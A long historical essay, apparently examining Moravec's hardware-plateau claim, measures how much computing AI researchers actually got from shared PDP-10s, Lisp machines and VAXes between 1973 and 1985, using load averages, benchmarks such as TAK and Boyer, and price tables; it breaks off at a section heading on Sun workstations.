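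The clearest measurement of what the load did to running times comes from Gabriel, in *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems*, the final report of a Stanford study that ran from 1981 to 1984. Richard Gabriel timed programs on SAIL's KL10 at loads from 0.2 to 10 and found this pattern:

E = C, when L is 1 or less

E = C × (1 + K(L − 1)), when L is more than 1

E is the time the user waits, C is the time the program needs with no competition, L is the load average and K is a constant. The waiting time is flat up to a load of 1 and then rises linearly. For this to make sense, L must count the program itself, so a load of 1 means the program is running alone.

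Gabriel's report gives no value for K. If K is 1, the formula reduces to E = C × L, which means that programs share the processor equally and each takes five times as long at a load of 5. A higher K would mean that the sharing itself wastes time. The KL10's cache could be one cause, because each program has to refill it with its own data when its turn comes. One small Lisp test took 0.75 seconds with the cache on and 6.95 seconds with it off.

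Gabriel warned that his formula was approximate and that he had not tried it on other machines. SUMEX (1976) had already reported a similar test on its KI10, plotting how long various jobs took to get one minute of processor time as the load rose. For small jobs the plot was also a straight line, and at a load of N each job got roughly 1/N of the processor, so K was about 1 there.

Large jobs did worse because the machine's memory could hold only two or three at a time, and the system had to keep moving the others to and from a fast disk. Above a load of 3 or 4, their waiting times grew faster than the load. The large jobs at SUMEX were mostly Lisp programs, so 1/N is, if anything, a generous estimate for AI work. SAIL's machine did not move programs to and from disk in this way, which may be why Gabriel's line stayed straight for loads up to 10.

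### The load through a working day

The July 1973 memo covers two PDP-10s that ran TENEX, a time-sharing system. One was at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company in Massachusetts, and the other was at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI). Both served users across the network, so the load was not all AI research. A program measured the load every three minutes and averaged the month's weekday readings for each hour of the day.

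BBN's load peaked at about 9.5 between one and two in the afternoon, Eastern time, and ISI's at about 7. The load began rising at seven or eight in the morning, and at BBN it dipped during the mid-morning coffee break and again at dinner. It then climbed to a second peak between nine and ten at night, when people came back to work. It dropped below 1 only in the early morning.

SUMEX-AIM kept more detailed records, and its processor is known, so it makes a better worked example. In April 1975 it had one KI10, which ran at about 0.72 MIPS. On an average weekday that month the load peaked at 3.7, around three in the afternoon. Dividing one by the other gives each running program

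0.72 ÷ 3.7 = 0.19 MIPS

and a program that needed ten minutes of processor time took 37. In the quietest hours the load was close to zero. By Gabriel's formula the program then had the full 0.72 MIPS and finished in ten minutes, so working at the right hour was worth nearly a factor of four.

A monthly average also hides short peaks in load. On Monday 19 May the load reached 7.7 for twenty minutes. If it had stayed that high, the ten-minute job would have taken an hour and a quarter. Afternoon loads on SUMEX often approached 10 for a minute or two.

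The table shows the same division for the other recorded peaks. The BBN and ISI figures are based on the assumption that both sites had KA10s, which ran at 0.38 MIPS. By 1980 SUMEX had two KI10s, but a program could run on only one at a time.

| Machine and date | Whole machine (MIPS) | Peak load | One program's share at the peak (MIPS) | Running alone (MIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBN, July 1973 | 0.38 | 9.5 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
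| ISI, July 1973 | 0.38 | 7 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| SUMEX, April 1975 | 0.72 | 3.7 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| SUMEX, 19 May 1975 | 0.72 | 7.7 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| SUMEX, April 1980 | 1.44 | 5.2 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

In *Intelligent Machines*, a longer version of his 1976 essay, Moravec (1977) again estimated that time-sharing cut the computing power available to each user by a factor of ten. That is about right for BBN's busiest hour. At SUMEX the usual afternoon reduction was closer to a factor of three to five, though swapping made it worse for big programs. Either way, a researcher's share during working hours was well below 1 MIPS throughout the decade.

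### Why a second processor helped less than expected

SUMEX told the National Institutes of Health, which paid for the facility, that by the spring of 1976 new projects had pushed its load "beyond productive limits". The overload was worst in prime time. Users found the machine too slow to work with above a load of 4 or 5, when 25 to 30 jobs were typically logged in. Work that took several minutes on a quiet machine then took tens of minutes.

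The staff had already moved their own file copying to the evening, set up a batch system for long jobs and persuaded programmers to work at night. These changes did little to reduce the midday load, because new work took up the capacity they freed. The staff would have preferred a KL10, but DEC would sell it only with new disks, tape drives and terminal equipment, at a net cost of more than $500,000. They bought a second KI10 instead and opened the dual-processor machine to test users on 16 May 1976.

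By late 1976 the users had filled both processors. SUMEX's *Community Growth and Project Synopses*, an appendix covering usage to April 1980, reports that the daily peak load then stayed between about 5.5 and 6 for more than three years. The staff described the load as self-limiting, with some help from overload controls they introduced early in 1978. At a load of 5.75 on two processors, a program got 0.25 MIPS, compared with 0.14 to 0.18 at the load of 4 or 5 where use of the single processor had levelled off. Doubling the hardware had therefore raised a midday user's speed by roughly half.

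When a shared computer responds quickly, more people log in and try bigger jobs, until it slows down enough that some of them leave. Sharing can therefore produce a plateau independently of the falling machine prices in Moravec's explanation.

Some of the added computing power also never reached users. According to *Hardware Performance Problems of Time-Shared Computers* (1977), a draft filed under McCarthy's initials at SAIL, an increase in a computer's advertised power never brings a proportionate increase in the number of users it can handle. The draft covers machines from the IBM 7090 to the KL10 and attributes the problem to their hardware, arguing that none of it allowed really efficient time-sharing.

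### What DENDRAL and MYCIN received

SUMEX's accounts show how much processor time whole projects used, including the hours when nobody was working, whereas load averages describe a program that is trying to run. The largest user was DENDRAL, which worked out the structures of organic molecules. MYCIN advised doctors on treating infections, SECS planned chemical syntheses, MOLGEN planned experiments in molecular genetics, and INTERNIST made diagnoses in internal medicine.

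DENDRAL used 957 hours of processor time between May 1979 and April 1980, or 80 hours a month. A month has about 730 hours, so this was 11 percent of one KI10 running day and night. At 0.72 MIPS, that is a continuous average of 0.08 MIPS for the entire project. The last column of the table divides the processor time by the hours project members spent logged in.

| Project, 1979–80 | Processor hours per month | Average share of one KI10 | Average speed (MIPS) | Processor minutes per hour logged in |
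|---|---|---|---|---|
| DENDRAL | 80 | 10.9% | 0.08 | 5.4 |
| MYCIN | 53 | 7.2% | 0.05 | 3.3 |
| SECS | 45 | 6.1% | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| MOLGEN | 34 | 4.7% | 0.03 | 2.7 |
| INTERNIST | 18 | 2.5% | 0.02 | 3.4 |

Someone working on MYCIN used about three minutes of computing time per hour at the terminal. Most of the other 57 minutes probably went on typing, reading and thinking, which would have taken time on a private machine too. So these numbers are a lower bound on the computing available to a researcher, and the shares at peak load are a better guide to how fast the machine felt.

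The accounts also show that a lot of computing time went unused. All projects, staff and system work used 7,661 processor hours that year, while two processors running nonstop would have provided about 17,600. Maintenance, breakdowns and operating system overhead explain part of the difference. But average use was below half despite a queue every afternoon, so the machine must have had many idle hours, most of them at night.

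Projects did get more computer time over the years. DENDRAL averaged about 46 hours a month from August 1974 to March 1975, and its use grew by around 70 percent in five years. The growth then seems to have stopped, even though SUMEX replaced its KI10s with a faster KL10 system in February 1983. According to SUMEX's *Annual Report* (1984), the largest user in the following year was the core AI research of the Heuristic Programming Project, Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford, with 383 hours. If the KL10 was 2.5 times as fast as a KI10, that equals 958 KI10 hours, almost exactly what DENDRAL used in 1979–80.

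The match is partly luck, since the figure drops to 766 with DEC's own ratio of 2 between the processors. SUMEX also warned against comparing the two periods, because the new operating system measured things differently and projects were leaving for their own computers and Lisp workstations. Still, these figures give no sign that the biggest project on a shared machine was getting much more computing in 1984 than in 1980.

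### The Stanford Cart at night

A good objection is that Moravec's chart shows the power available to "individual AI programs", and a program run at four in the morning, with nobody else on the machine, had nearly the full speed of the processor. On this view, the chart should plot the whole machine's speed, and the afternoon queue only inconvenienced the researcher.

For his doctorate, Moravec programmed the Stanford Cart, a robot vehicle about the size of a card table, to find its way around obstacles using a television camera. The Cart rolled forward about a metre, stopped, took nine pictures from slightly different positions and sent them by radio to the KL10. The program picked out distinctive points, worked out their distances and planned the next move. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) reports that each cycle took 10 to 15 minutes on a lightly loaded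 machine. An interesting obstacle course was at least 15 metres long and took three to five hours.

He could get a light load only between two and six in the morning on some nights, and on some weekend mornings. Load records from other sites also show that evenings were busy. BBN had its second peak at nine or ten at night, and one evening in May 1975 SUMEX's processor was 96 percent busy, largely with Lisp jobs that had moved to the evening to avoid the heavy daytime load.

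The experiment would have been impossible during the day. At a load of 5, with processor time shared equally, the Cart would have taken 50 to 75 minutes to travel each metre and 15 to 25 hours to complete the shortest interesting course, but the batteries for its video system lasted five hours at most.

Even at night, Moravec had little computer time to spare. In the last week before the laboratory moved to another building in 1979, he completed three runs of about 20 metres and had two false starts. He had to end one of the three just as the Cart was about to go through a narrow gap, because the batteries were running down and other users were arriving. The outdoor run needed daylight, which Moravec described as incompatible with getting much time on a shared computer. The run was so slow that shadows moved up to half a metre between steps, and the program treated the moving edges as fixed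 points.

So one program could have the whole machine, for perhaps four hours on a good night. Moravec's later captions clearly give the speed of the Cart's whole computer rather than one user's share of it. *Stanford Cart in 1979* puts it at a million calculations per second, and a slide from his web pages is titled *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)*. Both figures are below the 1.5 MIPS he gave the same KL10 elsewhere.

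Moravec increased the computing his programs did per step more by waiting longer than by using a faster computer. A few years before the obstacle program, he had written a simpler one that kept the Cart driving straight by tracking points on the horizon. It needed at most 15 seconds per step on the KA10. The obstacle program, which took ten minutes to move the Cart a metre, needed at least 40 times as long per step on a computer four or five times as fast, so at similar loads it did at least 160 times as much computing.

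Even working at night, Moravec could not make many attempts. In 1977 he complained that he often needed tens of pictures, and therefore hours, to see whether a change to his program had helped. He could not reasonably try ideas that would slow the program by another factor of ten.

People who were not programmers had even less use for the hours when few people were using the machine. SUMEX wanted physicians to try out its diagnostic programs but thought it unrealistic to expect them to come in at night, so they had only the share of the machine they could get at midday. But Gabriel thought that a time-shared machine could still be the better choice for someone who needed high absolute speed, even when a personal computer was more pleasant to use.

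It is legitimate to count either the speed of the whole machine or the share one researcher got, and the wording of the claim does not settle which is meant. The caption refers to programs, but in the abstract of the 1998 paper Moravec ties progress to the pace at which "AI researchers get access to faster hardware". In the 1970s, a long calculation that could wait until night ran at the speed of the whole machine, from about 0.4 MIPS on a KA10 to nearly 2 on a KL10. Someone writing and correcting a program in the afternoon got closer to 0.04 to 0.3 MIPS.

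### The 256K-word limit

At any hour, a program on the PDP-10 could refer to at most 2¹⁸, or 262,144, words of memory (256K), because addresses were 18 bits long. At 36 bits a word, this is about 1.2 megabytes. Lisp builds its data from pairs of addresses, and each pair fills one word. A Lisp program could therefore hold at most 262,144 pairs, and in practice it held fewer, because the Lisp system and the program's own instructions had to fit in the same space.

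This allowance was generous when the PDP-10s were new. In 1976 SUMEX's main memory was 512 pages of 512 words, the same size as the largest possible program, and the operating system occupied about a quarter of it. The fast disk that held waiting programs had room for five or six more of that size. A researcher with a big Lisp program ran short of real memory well before address length became a limit.

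Memory then became cheaper, but addresses stayed the same length. By the time of Gabriel's study, SAIL's KL10 had 3.3 million words of memory, about thirteen times as much as a program could address in MacLisp, the version of Lisp he timed there. This limit applied even to someone using the machine alone at three in the morning.

The PDP-6 already had this limit. Processors became about seven times faster from that machine to the KL10, but the largest program the standard AI computers could run stayed the same size from 1964 until at least the end of the 1970s.

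Moravec also ran into this limit. His program worked best with several pictures and its path-planning tables in memory at once, and he wrote that it taxed the KL10's memory limits as well as its speed. He expected a VAX, with its much larger address space, to solve the memory problem for a while but do "little (or nothing)" about the speed.

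## Lisp machines and the move to one computer per researcher

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT's AI laboratory, wanted to get rid of both the afternoon queue and the 256K-word limit by giving each researcher a Lisp machine, a single-user computer designed to run Lisp. In *The LISP Machine*, Greenblatt (1974) asked for room for programs equivalent to several million PDP-10 words, at least ten times the old limit. Each system would cost about $70,000, whereas a complete KA10 system had cost about $500,000. He promised that, with only one user, the machine would run at the same speed "at 3pm as 3am".

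Bigger programs needed longer addresses, which could make lists take up more memory. A Lisp pair fitted into one PDP-10 word, but Greenblatt planned 23-bit addresses and 32-bit words, so a pair would need two words. He saved space by using two bits of every word to indicate whether the list continued in the next word, continued at an address stored in the next word, or ended. A list stored in consecutive words then needed one word per element instead of two. Another five bits in each word gave the type of the data, so the processor could distinguish a number from a list while running a program.

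By 1977 MIT had a working prototype of its Lisp machine. In *LISP Machine Progress Report*, Bawden, Greenblatt and colleagues (1977) expected a commercial version to cost about $80,000. They wrote that its processor and disk were much cheaper than those of PDP-10 time-sharing systems but "comparable in speed". That comparison is ambiguous because PDP-10 processors varied widely in speed, with the KL10 four or five times as fast as the KA10.

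They objected to time-sharing because of memory as much as speed. Large Lisp programs such as MACSYMA, MIT's algebra system, interacted constantly with the user, so a shared computer had to reload them from disk almost every time someone typed, and could not do so fast enough.

The prototype itself had little memory. According to the *LISP Machine Progress Report*, a typical machine had 64K words, a quarter of what one PDP-10 program could address. The rest of its 16-million-word address space was on a disk, and the machine copied pieces into memory as the program needed them. Reading a word from memory took about 1 microsecond, while reaching the disk took about 25 milliseconds, 25,000 times as long. A big program therefore ran at the processor's full speed only while the parts it was using fitted in memory.

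MIT planned to put terminals in offices and processors in a machine room. A user who logged in would take a processor from the pool and keep it for the session. If money was short, there could be fewer processors than terminals, so MIT did not promise everyone a processor either.

### From MIT's prototype to Stanford's offices

MIT's next version was the CADR. Two companies grew out of the project. LISP Machine Inc. (LMI) was the first to sell a CADR, and Symbolics soon followed with a similar machine, the LM-2. Symbolics then designed the 3600, which had more hardware for Lisp. Xerox sold the Dolphin, the Dandelion and the much faster Dorado, which all ran Interlisp, the main dialect of Lisp besides MIT's. Texas Instruments later joined the market with the Explorer.

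The table combines the memory sizes Gabriel recorded with the purchases listed in SUMEX's *Annual Report-Year 13* (1986). It gives the range of memory available for the CADR and LM-2, and the memory of the machine Gabriel tested for the others. Virtual memory is the total a program can address, including the part on disk. Each date marks an early timing, purchase or mention, so some of the machines are older than the table suggests.

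| Machine | In use by | Memory (MB) | Virtual memory (MB) | Bought by SUMEX to end of 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADR | February 1981 | 1–16 | 64 | – |
| Xerox Dolphin | Summer 1981 | 1.8 | 8 | 5 |
| Symbolics LM-2 | November 1981 | 1–16 | 64 | 1 |
| Symbolics 3600 series | January 1983 | 6 | 1,150 | 10 |
| Xerox Dorado | February 1983 | 2 | 32 | 1 |
| Xerox Dandelion | January 1984 | 1.5 | – | 24 |
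| Xerox 1186 | Late 1985 | – | – | 20 |
| TI Explorer | Late 1985 | – | – | 20 |

SUMEX had 37 of these machines by early 1985 and added another 44 later that year, mostly through Defense Department money and gifts from manufacturers. It put them in offices and public work areas, and also used the donated machines for teaching. Five years earlier its whole community had shared two KI10 processors and a small DEC 2020.

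SUMEX also compared the workstations by price and performance. It described the early ones as slow and expensive. By 1986 the Explorer and the Symbolics 3600 were ten times as fast as the first machines, and the Xerox 1186 cost a third to a quarter as much. No single machine offered both gains. The 1186 cost 70 percent less than a Dolphin had in 1981 and ran about four times as fast, so a dollar bought

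4 ÷ 0.3 = 13

times as much speed after a little over four years. At the rate Moravec gave for computers in general in the 1980s, a doubling every 18 months, the gain would have been about sevenfold. If buyers had taken all of it as a lower price, as in his explanation of the plateau, the 1186 would have been no faster than the Dolphin. They took part of it as speed.

Researchers gradually moved their work off the shared computer. When SUMEX studied how people used its overloaded DEC 2060, the KL10 system that had replaced the KI10s, it found that use was split fairly evenly between Lisp research and tasks such as email, word processing and printing. Research had once made up a much larger share.

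By about 1989 Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory (KSL) had 34 Explorers, two Symbolics machines and 80 Apple Macintosh II computers, 15 of which had a Texas Instruments Lisp processor on an added board. It listed no Xerox machines, although SUMEX, which served many of the same researchers, had bought 50 by the end of 1985. The two counts may not cover exactly the same groups, but most of the Xerox machines seem to have gone within about four years, whereas SAIL had kept one KL10 for fifteen years.

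### Sixty thousand function calls

Neither the makers' cycle times nor their prices show how fast these computers ran Lisp. The most widely quoted measurement was a tiny program called TAK, which Gabriel timed on dozens of combinations of hardware and software. It takes three whole numbers and follows this rule:

tak(x, y, z) = z, when y is at least x

tak(x, y, z) = tak(tak(x − 1, y, z), tak(y − 1, z, x), tak(z − 1, x, y)), otherwise

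Starting from 18, 12 and 6, the function calls itself until it has made 63,609 calls and 47,706 subtractions, then returns 7, though the answer is of no interest. It came into use by accident when Stanford received its first Dolphins and McCarthy, suggesting a quick test, slightly misremembered a function by Ikuo Takeuchi, a Japanese researcher. Gabriel had collected too many timings to change it by the time he noticed the mistake.

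The times below come from Gabriel's report and from *Takeuchi function of various types* (1984), the SAIL file where he collected results. All are for compiled programs.

| Computer and Lisp | TAK (seconds) | Main reasons for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Cray-1, Portable Standard Lisp | 0.048 | – |
| KL10 at SAIL, MacLisp | 0.49–0.83 | Declarations, newer processor model |
| Dorado, Interlisp | 0.53 | – |
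| Symbolics 3600 | 0.59–0.63 | Compiler improvements |
| VAX-11/780, Franz Lisp | 1.1–27.6 | Compiler settings |
| Dandelion, Interlisp | 1.7 | – |
| DEC 2060, Interlisp | 2.0–13.3 | Method of compiling, swapping space |
| Symbolics LM-2 | 2.9–4.4 | – |
| CADR | 3.1–3.2 | – |
| Dolphin, Interlisp | 3.8–11.2 | New software, display on or off |

An optional unit that fetched instructions in advance cut the 3600's time to 0.43 seconds. Apart from the Cray-1, a supercomputer that few AI researchers could use, nothing in the table was much faster than the KL10. The 3600 and the Dorado matched the KL10, while the CADR took four to six times as long, at 49 microseconds per call against 8 to 13.

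The VAX figures show how much speed depends on software. The slowest Franz Lisp run took 27.6 seconds, using a debugging setting that sent every function call through a general-purpose routine, and arithmetic that had to work for any kind of number. With normal function calls the time fell to 7.7 seconds, and with arithmetic restricted to small whole numbers it fell to 2.1. Letting the compiler jump directly to the function reduced it to 1.1 seconds but made the function almost impossible to debug. The fastest run was 25 times as fast as the slowest on the same hardware. A C version took 1.35 seconds on that computer.

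The Dolphin's time fell similarly without new hardware, from 11.2 seconds in November 1981 to 5.7 in January 1982 and 5.2 in May. With the screen turned off, it took 3.8 seconds. A personal machine had to draw its own display, so a program did not get the whole processor even when there were no other users. *LISP Evaluation and Timing* (Masinter and Gabriel, 1982) estimated that drawing the display and checking the keyboard used up to 30 percent of the Dolphin's cycles.

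### Gabriel's warnings and a larger test

Gabriel regarded TAK as a good test of function calls and recursion but of very little else. Lisp programs make many calls, but they also build and search lists, which TAK never does. It also leaves no discarded data for the system to clear up. It is small enough to fit in a cache, so it overstates the speed of machines that have one. Some compilers replace the outermost call with a simple jump, so different machines were not always doing the same work.

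Masinter and Gabriel gave examples of what TAK missed. They estimated that function calls took only about a third of the Dolphin's time in ordinary use. Creating a new list pair took about 800 microseconds on the Dolphin and about 10 on a DEC 2060. Xerox had not yet moved that operation into microcode, and expected the time to fall to about 20 microseconds when it did. The Dolphin also divided whole numbers by repeated subtraction.

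A better check is a program by Robert Boyer that Gabriel included in his report. It proves that a logical statement is always true by rewriting it with about a hundred stored rules and then testing the result. This creates around 226,000 list pairs, so most systems have to pause to collect garbage, which means finding discarded pairs and freeing their memory. Gabriel listed garbage collection time separately from computing time, and the total below includes both.

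| Computer | TAK (seconds) | Boyer, computing | Boyer, garbage collection | Boyer, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X-MP | 0.04 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Symbolics 3600 | 0.60 | 12.0 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| KL10 at SAIL, MacLisp | 0.48 | 6.5 | 11.6 | 18.1 |
| Dorado | 0.52 | 17.1 | 13.2 | 30.3 |
| VAX-11/780, Franz Lisp at its fastest | 1.09 | 20.6 | 31.1 | 51.7 |
| PDP-10 Interlisp | 2.08 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 52.9 |
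| Dandelion | 1.67 | 74.6 | 44.4 | 119.0 |
| Dolphin | 3.84 | 101.1 | 31.3 | 132.4 |

The ranking is mostly the same on the theorem prover. The 3600, the KL10 and the Dorado are still the fastest after the Cray, and the Dolphin is still last. But the Dandelion took more than twice as long as PDP-10 Interlisp, which it had beaten on TAK. The KL10 computed nearly twice as fast as the 3600 but lost its lead during garbage collection. Garbage collection times are a less reliable comparison because they depend on how much memory a system sets aside, and the 3600 ran with 6 megabytes and a carefully tuned collector.

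On this evidence, the 3600 was about as fast as a whole KL10, within a factor of two. The Dolphin was seven or eight times slower, or about sixteen times slower excluding garbage collection.

### A Sunday morning in June 1981

Gabriel's tables do not include the KA10, the standard machine when Greenblatt began, but an online post by a user who signed as Rick does. On the morning of Sunday 14 June 1981, he ran the same Pascal program on a KA10, a KL10, a VAX-11/780 and a PERQ, a personal workstation. He ran it three times on each machine, with and without checks that array references stayed within bounds.

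| Computer | Processor time with checks (seconds) | Processor time without checks | Time on the clock without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KA10 | 48.6 | 39.4 | 44 |
| PERQ | 28.6 | 22 | 22 |
| VAX, Berkeley compiler | 77.0 | 15.8 | 17 |
| VAX, Carnegie Mellon compiler | 17.3 | 10.7 | 12 |
| KL10 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 31 |

For the PERQ all three figures are times on the clock, which Rick measured with his watch.

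The KL10 was 5.3 times as fast as the KA10 with checks and 5.4 times as fast without. Most of the earlier evidence for a factor of four or five came from DEC, so an outsider's test of a complete program helps confirm that figure. The test also makes Moravec's ratings of the two machines even harder to reconcile. With the better VAX compiler and no checks, the KL10 was about one and a half times as fast as the VAX, which agrees with Moravec's rating of 1.5 MIPS for the KL10. The KA10 was only about a quarter as fast as the VAX.

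If the KL10 took 0.49 to 0.83 seconds for TAK and the KA10 was 5.3 times slower, the KA10 would have taken 2.6 to 4.4 seconds. The CADR Lisp machine took 3.1 seconds. So the 1977 statement about comparable speed was about right for the MIT AI group's own KA10, but not for the KL10. The KA10 estimate applies a Pascal speed ratio to Lisp, so it could easily be wrong by half.

The last column shows that the PERQ finished sooner than the KL10, although its processor was three times slower. The KL10 needed 7.3 seconds of processor time, but Rick waited 31 seconds for its answer, compared with 22 seconds on the PERQ. Load alone does not explain the KL10's delay, because the few other people logged on were using less than half the machine, and sharing with one other busy program should only have doubled the wait. The rest of the delay may have come from moving the program in and out of memory, or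 from the way the system scheduled its users.

### Masinter's test with a real program

Larry Masinter, who worked on the Dolphin's software at Xerox, thought the only benchmarks worth considering were elapsed times. He ran KLONE, a large AI program, on a Dolphin and on a shared DEC-20 or KL10 (the processor in the larger DEC-20s) at various loads. The Dolphin was as fast as the shared machine when the shared machine's load average was 1.5.

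The result survives only in a secondhand account, a letter that Daniel Weinreb of MIT wrote to Gabriel in November 1981 and that is now part of *Takeuchi function of various types*. Weinreb was quoting from memory, but he had helped design the MIT Lisp machine and had no reason to favor a Xerox product. He called the test far more significant than any other he had seen.

At a load of 1.5 with equal sharing, a program gets two-thirds of the processor. On KLONE, then, a Dolphin did the work of two-thirds of a KL10. TAK gives a completely different answer. If *T* is a private machine's time and *C* is the time on an empty KL10, the two are equal when the load on the KL10 reaches

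L = T ÷ C

In November 1981 the Dolphin took 11.2 seconds, so TAK puts the break-even load somewhere between 13 and 23.

Much of this gap comes from comparing two dialects. The KL10's time of under a second was for MacLisp, but KLONE was an Interlisp program. In Interlisp, the DEC 2060 took 2.0 seconds to run TAK when the programmer compiled the functions together as a block, 4.6 with ordinary compilation, and about 13 when the system had little space for swapping code. Dividing 11.2 by those times gives break-even loads from 0.8 to 5.5, a range that includes Masinter's 1.5.

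Program size also mattered. Interlisp on the PDP-10 had to swap code in and out of its 18-bit address space, and garbage collection took longer the more memory was in use. Weinreb also mentioned that elapsed times on the DEC machine were well above its processor times even when nobody else was using it. The Dolphin, which had a larger address space, avoided some of these delays. Masinter's figure is therefore a better guide than TAK for a researcher running large Interlisp programs, but it applies to one program and came from the manufacturer.

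### What a machine of one's own changed

How much speed researchers gained depended on which computer they had been sharing. At MIT, the CADR's processor was about as fast as the KA10's, so researchers who moved from the KA10 to a CADR gained speed because they no longer had to share the processor. If five programs had been competing for the KA10 in the afternoon, a program now ran about five times as fast.

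Someone who had shared a KL10 gained much less at first. By the formula above, a CADR was as fast as a KL10 at a load of about 4 to 6, which was normal for an afternoon on a busy system. At night the CADR was slower. Moravec, who had the KL10 nearly to himself before dawn in 1979, would probably have lost most of his speed by switching to a CADR. From about 1983, a 3600 gave a researcher roughly the speed of an empty KL10 at any hour.

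This evidence fits Moravec's explanation well. A KL10 system cost about $900,000, enough to buy eleven Lisp machines at MIT's estimated price. On the TAK benchmark, eleven CADRs had the combined speed of two or three KL10s. Laboratories used the improvement in computing per dollar to get more machines rather than faster ones, and for several years a single program ran no faster than it had on a KL10.

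Lisp machines rose above the one-MIPS level before 1990. In tests by Richard Acuff of KSL, a problem-solving program called SOAR took 369 seconds on the original Explorer and 193 on a Symbolics 3645, a member of the 3600 family. In November 1988 the Explorer II took 94 seconds and the Explorer II Plus took 62, three times as fast as the Symbolics. A Lisp board for a Macintosh also beat the Symbolics, at 154 seconds. If the 3645 was about as fast as a KL10, the Explorer II Plus ran Lisp about three times as fast as a KL10. Acuff cautioned that the results depended heavily on the program, and in his other test the Symbolics was slower than the original Explorer. KSL also did not record how many of its 34 Explorers were the newer models.

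The wait between writing a program and running it also got shorter. The Explorer II Plus compiled SOAR, more than 10,000 lines of Lisp, in 78 seconds. A Sun 4/260 workstation took 307 seconds to compile it, though it ran the finished program slightly faster. For someone who changed a program many times a day, that difference in compile time could matter more than the running time.

Memory per researcher grew more than speed. In 1976, when two or three large jobs filled SUMEX's KI10, each had 0.3 to 0.45 megabytes of real memory. The Dolphin that Gabriel tested had 1.8 megabytes for one person, four to six times as much as each of those jobs. The 3600 he tested had 6 megabytes, thirteen to twenty times as much as each job on the KI10.

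The maximum program size grew even more. A PDP-10 program could address 256K words, a CADR program 16.8 million, and a 3600 program 268 million. Usable space grew less than address space, because a program much larger than the real memory spent its time waiting for the disk, and because the system software had also grown. The 3600's own software occupied about 5 million words, twenty times the size of the largest program a PDP-10 could run.

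## VAXes, Sun workstations and the date the plateau ended

Many AI groups of the early 1980s bought a VAX rather than Lisp machines. Moravec treated it as the typical AI computer of those years, at $100,000 for 1 MIPS. The speed is right by convention for the VAX-11/780, because that machine defines the unit. The $100,000 price is harder to find in the lists McCallum collected. The last column divides his listed price by his listed speed.

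| DEC computer | Year | List price | Speed (VAX-11/780 = 1) | Price per MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAX-11/780 | 1979 | $500,000 | 1.00 | $500,000 |
| VAX-11/780 | 1983 | $184,000 | 1.00 | $184,000 |
| VAX-11/750 | 1983 | $84,900 | 0.65 | $131,000 |
| KL10 system | 1983 | $496,000 | 1.16 | $428,000 |
| VAX-11/780 | 1985 | $145,000 | 1.00 | $145,000 |
| VAX-11/750 | 1985 | $51,000 | 0.65 | $78,000 |
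| VAX 8650 | 1985 | $400,000 | 7.00 | $57,000 |

With $100,000 in 1983, a group could afford the smaller 11/750, which ran at two-thirds of a MIPS, but not the 11/780. The first buyers of the 11/780 paid five times Moravec's figure. His prices fall by factors of ten, so an error of a factor of two in the early 1980s barely weakens the argument.

The comparison with the KL10 supports him better. In 1983 DEC was still selling KL10 systems for nearly $500,000, though they were only 16 percent faster than an 11/780, which cost $184,000. A laboratory that replaced a KL10 with a VAX got about the same speed for well under half the price, which is the trade he uses to explain the plateau.

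The VAX could also run bigger programs. Carnegie-Mellon University's *Proposal for a Joint Effort in Personal Scientific Computing* (1979) said that the short addresses of DEC's older machines, including the PDP-10, had slowed the university's work on image understanding and artificial intelligence. The VAX's 32-bit addresses removed that limit, so a VAX could be worth buying even for someone who already had a computer just as fast.

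Laboratories shared their VAXes, as they had their PDP-10s. With five programs running, each got about 0.2 MIPS on an 11/780 and 0.13 MIPS on an 11/750. On SUMEX's pair of KI10s, each program had received 0.28 MIPS at the usual afternoon peak in April 1980. A researcher whose group moved to a busy VAX could easily end up with less than that.

By 1985 a lack of faster VAXes no longer held laboratories back. The VAX 8650 ran at 7 MIPS and cost less than half as much as a KL10 had ten years earlier, so a laboratory that still had a KL10-sized budget could have bought two.

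### One MIPS as a goal

In August 1979 Carnegie Mellon's computer science department sent its proposal to several manufacturers, looking for a partner to build a personal computer for researchers. The department expected to have about 200 researchers by the mid-1980s, in AI and the rest of computer science, and wanted roughly one machine for each. A typical machine would execute a million instructions a second and have at least a megabyte of memory and a display of about a million points. People came to call this a "3M" machine, after the three millions.

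In *Earliest UNIX Workstations?*, a message to a Unix history mailing list, Donner (2023) recalled hearing the same three numbers as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon from Raj Reddy, who led the speech research there. Another contributor added a fourth, the "megapenny", or $10,000. The university had also hoped that such a machine would cost $10,000 by the mid-1980s, but warned that it might cost many times as much in 1979.

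The department admitted that 1 MIPS was a vague objective. It had in mind a machine that could run a simple statement in the programming language Pascal, one that adds two numbers and stores the sum, in two instructions of at most a microsecond each. It described such a machine as a personal computer with roughly the power of a medium-sized time-shared computer of the day.

In 1979 a leading AI university was planning to give its researchers, six years later, computers no faster than the ones they already shared, which is good evidence that the speed of a whole machine was not rising. The same plan would have raised each researcher's share of computing power several times over. Two hundred machines at $10,000 each would have cost $2 million, about the price of two KL10 systems. Two KL10s would have given 200 people a total of about 3 MIPS, while the personal computers would have given them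 200 MIPS. According to the proposal, researchers would no longer have to run big jobs at four in the morning or put up with text editing that became "intolerably slow in the afternoon".

Gordon Bell wrote in *Toward a History of (Personal) Workstations* that the proposal stimulated the design of several workstations, as powerful networked personal computers came to be called around 1981. Bell, who had directed engineering at DEC and helped write its history of the PDP-10, thought Carnegie Mellon had the right concept but got the details of the machine wrong because it had not allowed for the way technology was changing. He thought this led it to choose the wrong supplier, the maker of the PERQ. In Rick's Pascal test of 1981, the PERQ ran about half as fast as a VAX, so by that measure it was still well short of the target.

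Bell put the price of a workstation in 1985, the year Carnegie Mellon had aimed for, at anywhere from $10,000 to over $100,000, so the price Carnegie Mellon had hoped for was the bottom of the market. By then people were already asking for more speed. Crecine (1986), in *The next generation of personal computers*, predicted that machines with about 3 MIPS and at least 2 megabytes of memory would sell for $5,000 to $6,000 within two years. He was slightly optimistic about speed, since by McCallum's figures a Dell personal computer with Intel's 386 chip cost $4,499 in 1987 and ran at 2.15 MIPS.

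### How fast the Suns were

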